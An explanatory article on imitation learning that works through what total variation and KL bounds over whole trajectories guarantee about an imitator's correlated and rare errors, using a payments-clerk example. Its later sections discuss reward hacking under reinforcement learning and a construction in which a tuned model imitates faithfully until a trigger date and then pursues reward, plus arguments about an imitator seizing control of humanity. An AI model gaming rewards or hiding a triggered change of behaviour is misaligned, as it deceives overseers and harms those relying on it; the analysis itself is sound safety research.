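# What closeness to human behaviour over whole trajectories guarantees about an imitator's correlated errors

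## Imitating a person over a whole run

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from records of someone else doing it. The trained system is the imitator, and the person in the records is the demonstrator. Engineers began applying the method to driving in the late 1980s and later applied it to robots. The stage of language-model training in which a network learns to continue text that people wrote is also imitation learning. The method is appealing for safety because most people know roughly what to expect of a competent person at work, and a system that behaves like that person should bring about roughly the same results. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) aim for events with the imitator in charge to unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator acting throughout.

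No imitator is perfect, though, and its errors may not be random. They may share a cause, occur together in one run, or all push in the same direction. Whether closeness to human behaviour limits the damage in such cases depends on the probabilities of entire runs, and stating the question precisely requires some terms.

### The clerk and the assistant

A company wants an assistant to take over from a clerk who pays suppliers' invoices, so it records the clerk at work over many days and trains the assistant on the recordings. One batch of invoices takes 100 steps, such as opening an email, reading the invoice, finding the supplier in the database, typing an amount and confirming it. The number of steps in a run is the horizon, H, so here H = 100.

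Companies and researchers already collect data of this kind. For *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) had people carry out about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications while software logged every click, drag, scroll and keystroke. The recordings total about 55 hours, or about twenty seconds a task, so a 100-step batch is probably long by comparison. In 2026, Meta recorded its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to teach models routine computer work. It suspended the programme after staff protests and an internal leak, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

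At each step the clerk or the assistant receives an observation, such as a screen, and then takes an action, such as a keystroke. The history at a step is everything seen and done so far, including the current observation. A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after each history. The **environment** is everything else, including the payment software, the bank and the suppliers who send the emails. It amounts to a second rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation after a history and an action.

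The clerk has a policy too, even if nobody could write it down. The definition uses probabilities because people do not always respond to the same situation in the same way. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give the example of a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients by intuition. The agent varies the choices from night to night and could not state the probabilities behind them.

A **trajectory** is the full record of one run, from the first observation to the last action. Once a policy and an environment are fixed, every possible trajectory τ has a definite probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

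P(τ) = E(o₁) · π(a₁ | h₁) · E(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · … · π(a_H | h_H)

Here o is an observation, a is an action, h is a history, E is the environment's rule and π is the policy. The **trajectory law** is the probability distribution this product defines over all possible trajectories. P is the trajectory law when the clerk does the work, and Q is the trajectory law when the assistant does it.

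Suppose that at step 40 the software shows a "possible duplicate" warning with probability 0.05, and that the clerk overrides such warnings one time in five. A warning followed by an override then has probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 under P. If the assistant overrides half the time, the probability under Q is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The 0.05 is the same in both products because the environment is the same. P and Q differ only through the policies, as long as the suppliers and the software respond to the assistant as they did to the clerk.

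The product also shows why the whole run matters, since an early action changes the histories that later actions depend on. If the assistant opens the wrong supplier's file at step 12, step 13 begins from a screen that the clerk rarely reached, and the recordings may contain almost no examples of what to do there.

### Fitting the next action

The simplest method of imitation is **behaviour cloning**. It treats the recordings as a large set of prediction problems, each of which is to predict the clerk's next action from the history before it. A learner searches a set of candidate policies, called the **model class**, for the one that best predicts those actions. For a neural network, the model class is every policy that some setting of the network's parameters can produce.

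The usual measure of error for choosing the best policy is **log loss**, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the clerk's actual action. All logarithms here are natural. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.01 gives 4.6, and zero gives an infinite loss. Log loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The learner picks the policy with the smallest total loss over every step of every recorded run.

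Adding the logs of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the summed loss over one run is minus the log of the probability that the policy gives to the clerk's entire sequence of actions, given what the clerk saw. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) build their analysis on this observation in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Behaviour cloning with log loss is maximum likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's distribution over whole trajectories, even though the loss is computed one action at a time.

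Next-token prediction, the standard way of training a language model on text, is a special case. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The history is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) set out this correspondence in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, accordingly describe the training corpus as a collection of expert demonstrations of human behaviour.

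*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) uses the same recipe to train agents that act on a computer by typing commands, though the demonstrator is a stronger model, not a person. One command consists of several tokens, and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. A 100-step batch may therefore run to thousands of tokens. H can count either steps or tokens, since the probability of the run's actions is the same. The point where a trajectory is cut off does matter, because anything the demonstrator did afterwards never enters the loss. Dang and colleagues used limits between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

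Much of the theory assumes that the demonstrator's policy is in the model class. This assumption is called **realizability**, and its failure is called misspecification. Suppose the assistant's input holds only the last five screens, while the clerk remembers a note from the first email of the morning ("new bank details from today"). Then no setting of the assistant's parameters reproduces the clerk's policy, and more recordings will not help, so the distance between P and Q may have a minimum above zero. A network may also be too small to represent the behaviour. Foster and colleagues mostly assume realizability. So do Cohen and colleagues, but they point out that the class can in principle be as wide as the set of all computer programs that compute a policy.

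### Events, and three ways of going wrong

An **event** is any set of trajectories. "The assistant pays the wrong supplier at step 60" is the set of all records in which that happens. "Ten errors in a row" is also one event: the set of every record that contains ten consecutive wrong entries somewhere, whichever ten they are and whatever else the record contains. So is "every payment to this supplier is wrong by the same amount". The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories in it. (When there are infinitely many trajectories, mathematicians exclude some pathological sets, none of which anyone would meet in an office.)

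Under this definition, an event must be readable from the record, so a harm that leaves no trace there is not an event until someone extends the record to include it. The record can be any size. If fifty copies of the assistant work in fifty branches, one record can hold all fifty runs, and "every copy makes the same wrong payment" is then an event.

An error is a wrong entry, and both the clerk and the assistant make them. The number of errors matters, but so does how they are correlated, as a comparison of two imaginary assistants shows. Suppose each of the 100 steps involves one entry.

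The first assistant makes typing slips. Each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, **independently** of the others. At least one error occurs in 63% of runs, but the probability of ten wrong entries in a row is below one in a billion billion.

The second assistant makes no isolated mistakes, but in 1% of runs it opens the wrong ledger at the start and gets all 100 entries wrong. Its errors are **correlated**, meaning that after one wrong entry, the next is almost certain to be wrong too. Only 1% of its runs contain any errors, and each of those contains a streak of ten wrong entries.

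An auditor who checks one step at random will find an error 1% of the time with either assistant, but the probability of ten errors in a row differs between them by a factor of more than ten million billion. Any safety case based on per-step accuracy therefore also needs an assumption about the pattern of errors across steps. The usual assumption is that errors are independent, which would be false if they shared a cause.

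A **systematic** error recurs in the same direction because it has a common cause. For example, an assistant that misreads the continental "1.250" (one thousand two hundred and fifty) as one and a quarter underpays every such invoice, in every run and in every copy. A second copy would be no use as a check, because it would make the same mistake. Systematic errors are often correlated as well, since a batch with one continental invoice tends to contain others, but they can also be independent. An assistant that drops the final digit of an amount in a random 1% of entries makes independent errors that all underpay the company's suppliers.

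### Measuring the distance between two laws

The trajectory law assigns a probability to every event, so it fully describes the pattern of errors. But it is very large, with one number for each possible record, so theorists summarise the difference between two such laws in a single number. Four of these summaries matter here.

**Total variation distance** (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two laws give to the same event:

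TV(P, Q) = max over events B of |P(B) − Q(B)| = ½ Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)|

It runs from 0, when the laws are identical, to 1, when no trajectory is possible under both.

**KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler) is an average log-ratio:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ) / Q(τ)]

Forward KL, KL(P||Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over the clerk's runs, which are drawn from P. The ratio P/Q is how many times likelier a run is under P than under Q. Forward KL grows large when the clerk does things that the assistant almost never does. Reverse KL, KL(Q||P), swaps P and Q, so it averages over the assistant's runs and grows large when the assistant does things that the clerk almost never does. Both have a minimum of 0 and no upper limit. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) explain in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that minimising the expected log loss over whole sequences is equivalent to minimising forward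 KL.

**Squared Hellinger distance** compares square roots of probabilities:

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

The H here stands for Hellinger, not the horizon. The distance is symmetric and lies between 0 and 2, so it stays finite even where KL is infinite. This is partly why Foster and colleagues find it the more natural measure for analysing log loss. Comparing constants across papers requires care because Sriraman and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the sum, whereas Foster and colleagues and Rohatgi and colleagues do not.

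In this example, each run has one of two outcomes, "every payment right" or "some payment wrong". The clerk gets some payment wrong in 2% of runs and the assistant in 10%. The largest difference in probability on any event is 0.10 − 0.02, so the TV is 0.08. The forward KL is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.10), or about 0.051. The reverse KL is 0.90 × log(0.90/0.98) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.02), or about 0.084. The squared Hellinger distance is (√0.98 − √0.90)² + (√0.02 − √0.10)², or about 0.032. The second column below gives the same quantities for a clerk who never makes a wrong payment.

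| Measure | Clerk errs in 2% of runs, assistant in 10% | Clerk never errs, assistant errs in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Forward KL | 0.051 | 0.105 |
| Reverse KL | 0.084 | infinite |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.032 | 0.103 |

Reverse KL is infinite in the second column because the assistant sometimes does something the clerk never does, and the log-ratio for such a run is infinite. These runs barely affect the other three measures.

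Sorting runs into two outcomes can hide a difference between the laws but cannot create one, so the distances between the full laws are at least as large as the two-outcome distances, and can be much larger. Suppose the assistant made a wrong payment in exactly 2% of runs, as the clerk does, but its wrong payments always underpaid the same supplier. All four measures would be zero on the two-outcome summary, which hides this systematic error, but positive on full trajectories.

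The company cannot list every bad event in advance, and it does not know whether the assistant's errors will be independent, correlated or systematic. It wants one number for the distance between P and Q as wholes that limits the harm from all of these patterns. Total variation distance is the obvious candidate because its definition covers every event.

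## Why a total variation bound holds for every pattern of errors

Total variation distance is the largest gap between P and Q on any event, so the gap on one particular event B cannot exceed it. The **event inequality** follows in one line:

Q(B) − P(B) ≤ |Q(B) − P(B)| ≤ TV(P, Q), and therefore Q(B) ≤ P(B) + TV(P, Q)

If the clerk pays a wrong supplier in 2% of runs and the TV is 0.03, the assistant does so in at most 5% of runs. The proof does not depend on how errors at different steps are related, because TV is defined as a maximum over all events, whatever pattern of errors they describe. Nobody has to name the event beforehand, so the bound also covers a kind of accident that the company first thinks of after it has happened.

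Total variation also gives a lower bound, Q(B) ≥ P(B) − TV(P, Q), which is useful for good events. If the clerk finishes a batch on time in 95% of runs, the assistant does so in at least 92%.

Some event always attains the maximum, and Roch (2023) identifies one in *Coupling*, a chapter of a probability textbook, by starting with an empty event B and adding trajectories one at a time. Each trajectory that is more likely under Q than under P widens the gap Q(B) − P(B), and each one that is more likely under P narrows it. The gap is therefore widest when B contains every trajectory that is more likely for the assistant and none that is more likely for the clerk. Since both laws sum to 1, the assistant's total excess on those trajectories equals the clerk's total excess on the rest, which is why TV is also half the sum of |P(τ) − Q(τ)|.

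### Generating the two runs together

A second proof is longer but shows more clearly what the number means. A **coupling** of P and Q is a procedure that generates a pair of runs, one for the clerk and one for the assistant. Taken alone, the clerk's run must follow P and the assistant's must follow Q, but the two may depend on each other in any way. If B happens in the assistant's run and not in the clerk's, the runs differ. So in any coupling, Q(B) − P(B) is at most the probability that the runs differ.

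Most couplings make this probability needlessly large. The clerk overrides one duplicate warning in five. If the assistant has learned exactly the same policy and each decides independently, they will disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of warnings. A better coupling has both use the same random draw, so they never disagree.

Roch constructs the best possible coupling, in which the runs differ with probability exactly TV. The smaller of P(τ) and Q(τ), summed over all trajectories, equals 1 − TV. With probability 1 − TV, the coupling draws one trajectory in proportion to these smaller values and gives it to both the clerk and the assistant. Otherwise, it draws the clerk's run from the trajectories where P is larger, in proportion to P(τ) − Q(τ), and the assistant's run from those where Q is larger, in proportion to Q(τ) − P(τ).

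The clerk gets every payment right in 98% of runs and some payment wrong in 2%. For the assistant, the figures are 90% and 10%. The smaller figure is 90% for "every payment right" and 2% for "some payment wrong", so the clerk and the assistant have the same outcome in 90% + 2% = 92% of pairs. In the other 8%, the clerk gets every payment right and the assistant gets some payment wrong. The clerk therefore gets every payment right in 90% + 8% = 98% of pairs, which matches the clerk's original rate.

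In this sense the assistant acts exactly as the clerk would except in a fraction TV of runs. In those runs its errors may follow any pattern. They may be independent, each may trigger the next, or all of them may favour one supplier. At worst, all of those runs fall inside B, which adds TV to the clerk's own probability of B. The coupling only accounts for probability across runs, so nobody can tell from Tuesday's batch whether the clerk would have done the same.

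The coupling also limits the difference in average cost. The costs of the two runs in a pair can differ only in a fraction TV of pairs. If the cost of a run always lies between 0 and C, they differ by at most C in those pairs, so the assistant's average cost exceeds the clerk's by at most C × TV. With a C of £200,000 and a TV of 0.01, that is £2,000 a batch.

When the demonstrator always responds to the same history in the same way, TV is the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at least once during the run. Foster and colleagues build their main proof on this probability. They show that it is the same whether one follows the imitator's runs and asks what the demonstrator would have done, or follows the demonstrator's runs and asks what the imitator would have done. This helps the company, which has recordings of the clerk before it lets the assistant handle a real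 payment. The result does not carry over directly to a demonstrator who acts partly at random, because independent choices can disagree often even when the policies match, as the warning example shows.

### Four patterns with the same error rate

Suppose now that the clerk never makes a wrong entry, and that the assistant differs from the clerk only in getting each entry wrong with probability 0.001. A batch has 100 steps with one entry each. A catastrophe is a batch with at least ten wrong entries, enough for the bank to freeze the company's account.

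The clerk's probability of a catastrophe is zero, so the event inequality reduces to Q(B) ≤ TV. Because the clerk never makes an error, TV is the probability that the assistant makes at least one. That probability depends on how the errors are distributed across steps, so we compare four patterns.

If the errors are independent, a run has no errors with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so TV is 0.095. Any ten particular entries are all wrong with probability 10⁻³⁰, and there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten entries from 100. Multiplying these and correcting slightly for the other 90 entries gives a catastrophe probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

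If all the steps fail together, each step is still wrong with probability 0.001, but one run in a thousand is wrong from start to finish and the rest have no errors.

The errors might instead come in clusters. Suppose the batch is divided into ten blocks of ten entries, and in 1% of runs every entry in one randomly chosen block is wrong. A given entry is wrong with probability 0.01 × 1/10 = 0.001, as before, but 1% of runs end in catastrophe.

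Finally, the errors might be mutually exclusive, so that a run never contains more than one. The 100 error probabilities then add up, so one run in ten has an error.

| Pattern of errors | Total variation distance | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.095 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| All steps fail together | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Clusters of ten | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Never more than one | 0.1 | 0 |

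The catastrophe probability never exceeds the total variation distance, and it equals that distance for clusters and for total failure. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ in every case, which is too low by a factor of about 600 trillion if the errors come in clusters of ten.

A policy can easily produce any of these patterns, because it can take account of everything that has happened so far in the run. An assistant produces total failure if it errs at the first step with probability 0.001 and then errs at every later step only if it erred at the first. It produces the mutually exclusive pattern if it errs with probability 0.001 at the first step, very slightly more at each later step, and never again after its first error. We would have to measure how strongly the errors of real systems cluster, but the event inequality holds however strongly they do.

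However, TV is a poor measure of how dangerous a pattern of errors is. It is largest for the mutually exclusive errors, which cause no catastrophe, and smallest for total failure. The average number of errors per run is 0.1 in all four cases, so spreading the errors over more runs raises the TV, even though it does less harm in each affected run.

That average gives another bound, which does not require the errors to be independent. If more than 1% of runs had ten or more errors, the average would be above 0.1, so a catastrophe that takes ten errors can happen in at most 1% of runs. The worst possible pattern is errors in clusters of ten. When errors are independent, this limit is tighter than the TV of 0.095. But it works only for events that require many errors. If one misplaced digit could empty the account, a catastrophe might happen in as many as 10% of runs, and TV would still bound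 its probability.

### Common events and rare ones

P(B) and TV alone cannot give a better bound on Q(B). If Q is P with a probability of 0.01 moved from trajectories outside B to trajectories inside B, then the TV is 0.01 and Q(B) is exactly P(B) + 0.01. The same construction works for any amount up to 1 − P(B).

This matters most when B is rare. With a TV of only 0.01, an event that happens to the clerk once in a billion runs can happen to the assistant once in a hundred, which is ten million times as often. The same TV would allow an event to go from 1% to 2%. Cohen and colleagues argue that people should worry far more about the first change than the second. They point out that people already keep truly devastating events below a 1% chance, and that when a demonstrator never lets something happen, "there might be an arbitrarily good reason for that". The limit on average cost has the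 same weakness, because it needs a maximum cost C, and nobody can say what C is for the worst events.

The company would need a TV below one in a billion to guarantee that a one-in-a-billion event keeps a probability below two in a billion. At a thousand batches a day, the coupled runs would then differ less than once in 2,700 years.

A small TV also allows an occasional disaster that is very hard to detect in advance. Suppose the clerk and the assistant are equally likely to have produced a run, and a judge must say which one did after seeing its record. The judge's best strategy is to answer "assistant" whenever the run is more likely under Q, which succeeds with probability ½ + ½TV. At a TV of 0.01, the judge is right only 50.5% of the time.

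Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue informally in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator that took control of humanity and let it die out would be a very poor imitation and easy to tell from a person. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. If B is this disaster, P(B) is zero or close to it, so by the event inequality Q(B) can be little more than TV. The argument is convincing against an imitator that would usually cause the disaster, since its TV would be close to 1 and a single run would normally expose it. An imitator that caused the disaster in 1% of runs would be harder to detect, because a tester would need about 300 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The argument therefore works only if TV is very small, and how small depends on the acceptable risk of B.

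Cryptographers have the same difficulty with rare events. In security proofs, they often replace a real distribution, such as that of digital signatures, with a simulated one, and need to show that an attack that succeeds on the real distribution also succeeds on the simulated one. Bai, Langlois and colleagues note in *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography* that TV, which they call statistical distance, helps only if it is smaller than the attack's probability of success. Proofs have to cover attacks that rarely succeed, so the distance has to be tiny. They use ratios of probabilities instead, which lets them prove security for schemes with smaller signatures and smaller stored tables.

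Their simplest ratio bound carries over to imitation. Let R be the largest value of Q(τ)/P(τ) over all trajectories. Every trajectory in B is then at most R times as likely under Q as under P, and adding them up gives

Q(B) ≤ R × P(B)

This guarantee is multiplicative, whereas the one from TV is additive. The table compares the two for three events.

| Probability for the clerk | Limit for the assistant if TV = 0.01 | Limit for the assistant if R = 2 |
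|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| One in a billion | About 1% | Two in a billion |

The additive guarantee is better for common events, but a ratio bound can be useful for rare ones even when R is large. With R = 1,000, the probability of a one-in-a-billion event rises to at most one in a million, even though the TV could be as high as 0.999.

R is far harder to keep small than TV. If the assistant makes even one kind of mistake that the clerk never makes, however rarely, R is infinite. R is infinite in all four of the patterns above, although TV was never more than 0.1. An imitator could limit R by keeping its probability for each action below some multiple of the demonstrator's, but these multiples compound over a run. A factor of 1.01 at each of 100 steps allows a factor of 2.7 overall. Cohen and colleagues obtain a limit of this kind by having their imitator hand over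 to the demonstrator when it is unsure.

A compromise is to tolerate a few runs with a large ratio. If δ is the probability that the assistant produces a run whose ratio exceeds R, then

Q(B) ≤ R × P(B) + δ

because the runs in B either respect the ratio or belong to the exceptional fraction δ. Researchers on data privacy routinely work with guarantees of this form. Here δ is again additive, so it has to be smaller than the risk one is prepared to accept. KL divergence, taken in the right direction, also says more about rare events than TV does.

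### Consequences after the run ends

Much of the harm from a wrong payment comes later. A supplier who goes unpaid in March may go bankrupt in September, long after the record of the run ends. The event inequality can also cover the bankruptcy if one condition holds.

Let K(c | τ) be the probability that a later consequence c follows a run with record τ, and suppose that K is the same whoever did the work. The probability of the run together with its consequence is P(τ) × K(c | τ) for the clerk and Q(τ) × K(c | τ) for the assistant. The TV between these two longer laws is

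½ Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)| × K(c | τ) = ½ Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)| = TV(P, Q)

The first sum runs over both τ and c. For each record τ, the values of K add up to 1 over c, so K drops out. Including the consequences therefore leaves the distance unchanged, however many there are and however far in the future. The probability of a bankruptcy therefore rises by at most TV when the assistant replaces the clerk, even if nobody understands how wrong payments lead to bankruptcies.

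The condition is that the environment responds to the actions and not to who took them. Cohen and colleagues call such an environment **fair**. In their setting, the imitator and the demonstrator take turns within one run, and the record shows who chose each action. The environment's next observation must not depend on those labels. Nor may the demonstrator act differently on learning that the imitator chose the earlier actions. A clerk who checks figures less carefully because "the system" entered them would break this condition. Cohen and colleagues remark that it is unclear what imitation achieves if the environment treats identical actions differently.

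Whether an environment is fair depends partly on what counts as an action. If the assistant answers an email within a second, a supplier may guess that no person wrote the answer. If the record contains only the text of the email, the supplier appears to respond to who sent it. Recording the time of each action fixes this, but the clerk never replies that fast, so the total variation distance may now be close to 1. The company could solve both problems by delaying the assistant's replies to match the clerk's timing.

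Other cases have no such remedy. Suppose fraudsters send the clerk a fake notice of new bank details in 0.1% of runs, but send the assistant one in 5% of runs after the company announces that software now pays its invoices. The assistant has copied the clerk's policy perfectly, so it also believes half of these notices, and fraudulent payments rise from 0.05% of runs to 2.5%. The event inequality still holds for the actual trajectory laws, whose TV is at least 0.049 because the notices are part of the record. But a company that compared only the two policies, and assumed that everyone else would behave as before, would calculate a distance of zero.

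## What KL divergence adds and why its direction matters

A bound on total variation distance gives little protection against accidents that the clerk almost never causes, and a bound on the largest ratio Q/P no longer holds if the assistant makes even one new kind of mistake. KL divergence is a compromise, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio over runs instead of taking the largest value. We can average over the clerk's runs or the assistant's, and the choice matters a great deal for rare events.

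### From whole runs to a single event

To get from KL to the probability of an event B, replace the record of each run with one fact, "B happened" or "B did not happen". The **data-processing inequality** states that a simplification of this kind can never raise the KL divergence. For two laws that give B the probabilities p and q, the two-outcome divergence is

kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

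and the inequality reads

kl(Q(B), P(B)) ≤ KL(Q||P) and kl(P(B), Q(B)) ≤ KL(P||Q)

The inequality holds because the full divergence is the two-outcome divergence plus a remainder, which is the average of the divergence among runs inside B and the divergence among runs outside it. KL is never negative, so the two-outcome divergence is at most the full divergence. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive a family of bounds by making this reduction and then finding simple lower bounds on kl.

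The best-known such expression is 2(p − q)². Hold q fixed and vary p. Both kl(p, q) and 2(p − q)² are zero and flat at p = q. Away from that point, kl has second derivative 1/[p(1 − p)], which is at least 4, while 2(p − q)² has second derivative exactly 4, so kl never falls below it. Every event therefore satisfies |Q(B) − P(B)| ≤ √(KL/2), which gives **Pinsker's inequality**:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2)

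Pinsker's inequality limits TV using KL in either direction. A KL of 0.01 limits TV to about 0.07, but once KL reaches 2 the limit is 1 or more, which is uninformative because TV can't exceed 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) also gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), whose limit stays below 1 for any finite KL but is already about 0.93 at a KL of 2.

Pinsker's inequality converts KL into TV, so it brings back TV's weakness. With a KL of 0.01, it allows a one-in-a-billion event to happen in 7% of the assistant's runs. Using kl directly gives tighter limits.

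### Two bounds for rare events

In the reverse direction, kl(Q(B), P(B)) is at least Q(B) log(1/P(B)) − log 2, because the terms that involve only Q(B) never add up to less than −log 2, and the one remaining term is not negative. Rearranging gives

Q(B) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + log 2) / log(1/P(B))

In the forward direction, the simplest case is an event that the clerk never causes. With P(B) = 0, the two-outcome divergence is log[1/(1 − Q(B))], so

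Q(B) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(P||Q))

When KL is small, this limit is almost equal to KL itself. The limit cannot be tightened, because an assistant can reach it. For example, an assistant that in 1% of runs does something the clerk never does, and otherwise behaves exactly like the clerk, has a forward KL of −log 0.99, or about 0.01005, for which the formula gives exactly 1%.

The reverse formula is less precise, and it is far too loose at small KL because its log 2 term remains even when KL is zero. The exact limit is the largest Q(B) that the two-outcome inequality permits. No formula gives it, but a computer can find it numerically, as the lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommend. The table shows the results for a KL of 0.01.

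| Limit on Q(B) when KL = 0.01 | Clerk causes B in 10% of runs | Clerk causes B once in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker, either direction | 17% | 7% |
| Forward KL, solved exactly | 14.8% | 1% |
| Reverse KL, formula with log 2 | 31% | 3.4% |
| Reverse KL, solved exactly | 14.5% | 0.08% |

For the common event, the direction hardly matters. For the rare one, the reverse limit is about twelve times lower than the forward limit.

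Even so, 0.08% is roughly 800,000 times the clerk's own rate. The reverse limit also falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of P(B). For an event the clerk causes once in a billion billion runs, the limit is still about 0.03%, and it reaches zero only when P(B) = 0.

### Why log loss controls the weaker direction

Because reverse KL is infinite if the assistant ever does something that the clerk never does, a finite value rules out such acts altogether.

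Training with log loss does not provide this guarantee, because it minimises forward KL, which scores the assistant only on actions the clerk took. Suppose the clerk never empties the company's account, and the assistant does so in one run in a million. The mistake affects the loss only by taking that millionth of probability away from things the clerk does, so forward KL rises by about 0.000001. Reverse KL is infinite, because the clerk never empties the account. A standard language model gives every token some probability above zero, so its reverse KL from the clerk is infinite if there is any sequence of tokens the clerk would never type.

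Reverse KL completely rules out an act only if the person has no chance of committing it. If the clerk would empty the account with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ rather than never, the reverse KL in this example falls from infinity to about 0.0002. Nobody can establish from recordings that a probability is exactly zero.

Training for a small reverse KL is also hard when the demonstrator is a person. It requires the probability that the demonstrator would have taken the actions the learner is likely to take, and recordings of a clerk's work contain actions but no probabilities. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, study this kind of training with another model as the demonstrator. In every setting they analyse, the learner receives at least the probability that the demonstrator gives to each action taken, whether the learner or the demonstrator took it.

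Reverse KL has its own weakness, because it can stay small when an imitator never does something that the human does. Suppose a notice of new bank details arrives in 4% of runs, and the clerk phones the supplier to check half of these notices. An assistant that never phones but otherwise matches the clerk has a reverse KL of 0.04 × log 2, or about 0.03, although twice as many notices go unchecked. Its forward KL is infinite, because the clerk does something that the assistant never does. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same effect in language models trained under a reverse-KL penalty, where a model can abandon most of the reference model's ways of reasoning and keep a few shortcuts with only a small penalty.

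### When harm has no ceiling

Like a bound on TV, a bound on forward KL limits average harm only if the harm from a single run is capped, because the assistant may still do something unheard of in one run in a million.

Reverse KL looks more promising, because it limits the assistant to harms that the clerk sometimes causes. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the clerk's probability of causing a loss falls as the loss grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a second distribution can then be arbitrarily close to the first in KL and still have an arbitrarily large average. They study the reward that a model earns in training, but the theorem holds for any quantity, including harm.

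Suppose the clerk loses more than £t in a run with probability 1/t², for every t above 1, so the average loss is £2. If an assistant raises the probability of losing more than £1 billion from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁶ and otherwise keeps the same pattern of losses, its average loss is more than £1,000, but its reverse KL is only about 0.00003. If it instead raises the probability of losing more than £1 trillion from 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻⁹, its average loss still exceeds £1,000, but its reverse KL is about a thousand times smaller. With even larger losses, the same average harm is possible at an even smaller reverse KL.

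This does not work if the probabilities fall exponentially or faster. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average is then bounded, and that it approaches the clerk's as KL goes to zero. They found mostly light tails in the scores that two reward models give to text, but that is not evidence about accidents. A company's loss has a ceiling in practice because bankruptcy limits how much it can lose. The ceiling on harm to everyone else may be too high to be useful.

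### When reinforcement learning follows imitation

After imitation, developers usually train the model further by **reinforcement learning**, in which the model tries many responses, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The score, or **reward**, never matches exactly what the developers want, and models find unintended ways to earn it. To limit this, developers often penalise the model for moving away from the imitator it started as. The penalty is usually the KL divergence from the tuned model to the imitator, which is the direction that is strict about rare events.

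Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this precaution is unreliable because it compares the tuned model with the imitator, which is only a model of the person. Let T be the trajectory law of the tuned model. The penalty keeps KL(T||Q) small, and the original training keeps KL(P||Q) small, but together these do not guarantee that KL(T||P) is small, which is what the company needs.

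KL divergence does not satisfy the **triangle inequality**, the rule that makes two towns within ten miles of a third lie within twenty miles of each other. Suppose the clerk (P) never empties the account, the imitator (Q) does so in 0.5% of runs, and the tuned model (T) is identical to the imitator. Then KL(T||Q) is zero and KL(P||Q) is 0.005, but KL(T||P) is infinite.

Total variation (TV) distance, unlike KL divergence, obeys the triangle inequality. If both known divergences are at most 0.01, Pinsker's inequality puts the tuned model within about 0.14 of the clerk in TV. But this guarantee is additive, so it loses reverse KL's strictness about rare events, and it is useful only when both divergences are very small.

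Developers usually allow more. KL is measured in **nats** when it is computed with natural logarithms. If a tuned model produces only runs where B happens, in the same proportions as the imitator, then B is certain and the model's KL divergence from the imitator is log(1/Q(B)) nats, regardless of what the person would have done. A limit of 10 nats is therefore enough to make certain anything that the imitator does once in 22,000 runs, and 20 nats is enough for anything it does once in 485 million.

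### How an imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

This would matter less if a good imitator gave almost no probability to acts the person would never commit. The main theorem in the 2024 paper concerns an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of the person. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, raises the weight of programs that predict the recordings well, and averages the programs' predictions.

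Any program that describes the clerk has an altered version with one extra clause: after the first invoice dated 2030, do whatever earns the most reward. If all the recordings are older than that, both programs fit them equally well. If the clause makes the program only 100 bits longer, the altered program has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight, and a tuned model that follows the clause incurs a KL divergence of at most 100 × log 2, or about 69 nats. This bound covers the entire run, however long it lasts. Because the divergence of a run is the sum of its expected divergences at each step, the tuned model can also imitate faithfully until 2030 and use all of its permitted divergence then.

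More recordings help little, because they rule out clauses about events that have already happened, but there is always some simple event that has not happened yet. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the shortest description of such an event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

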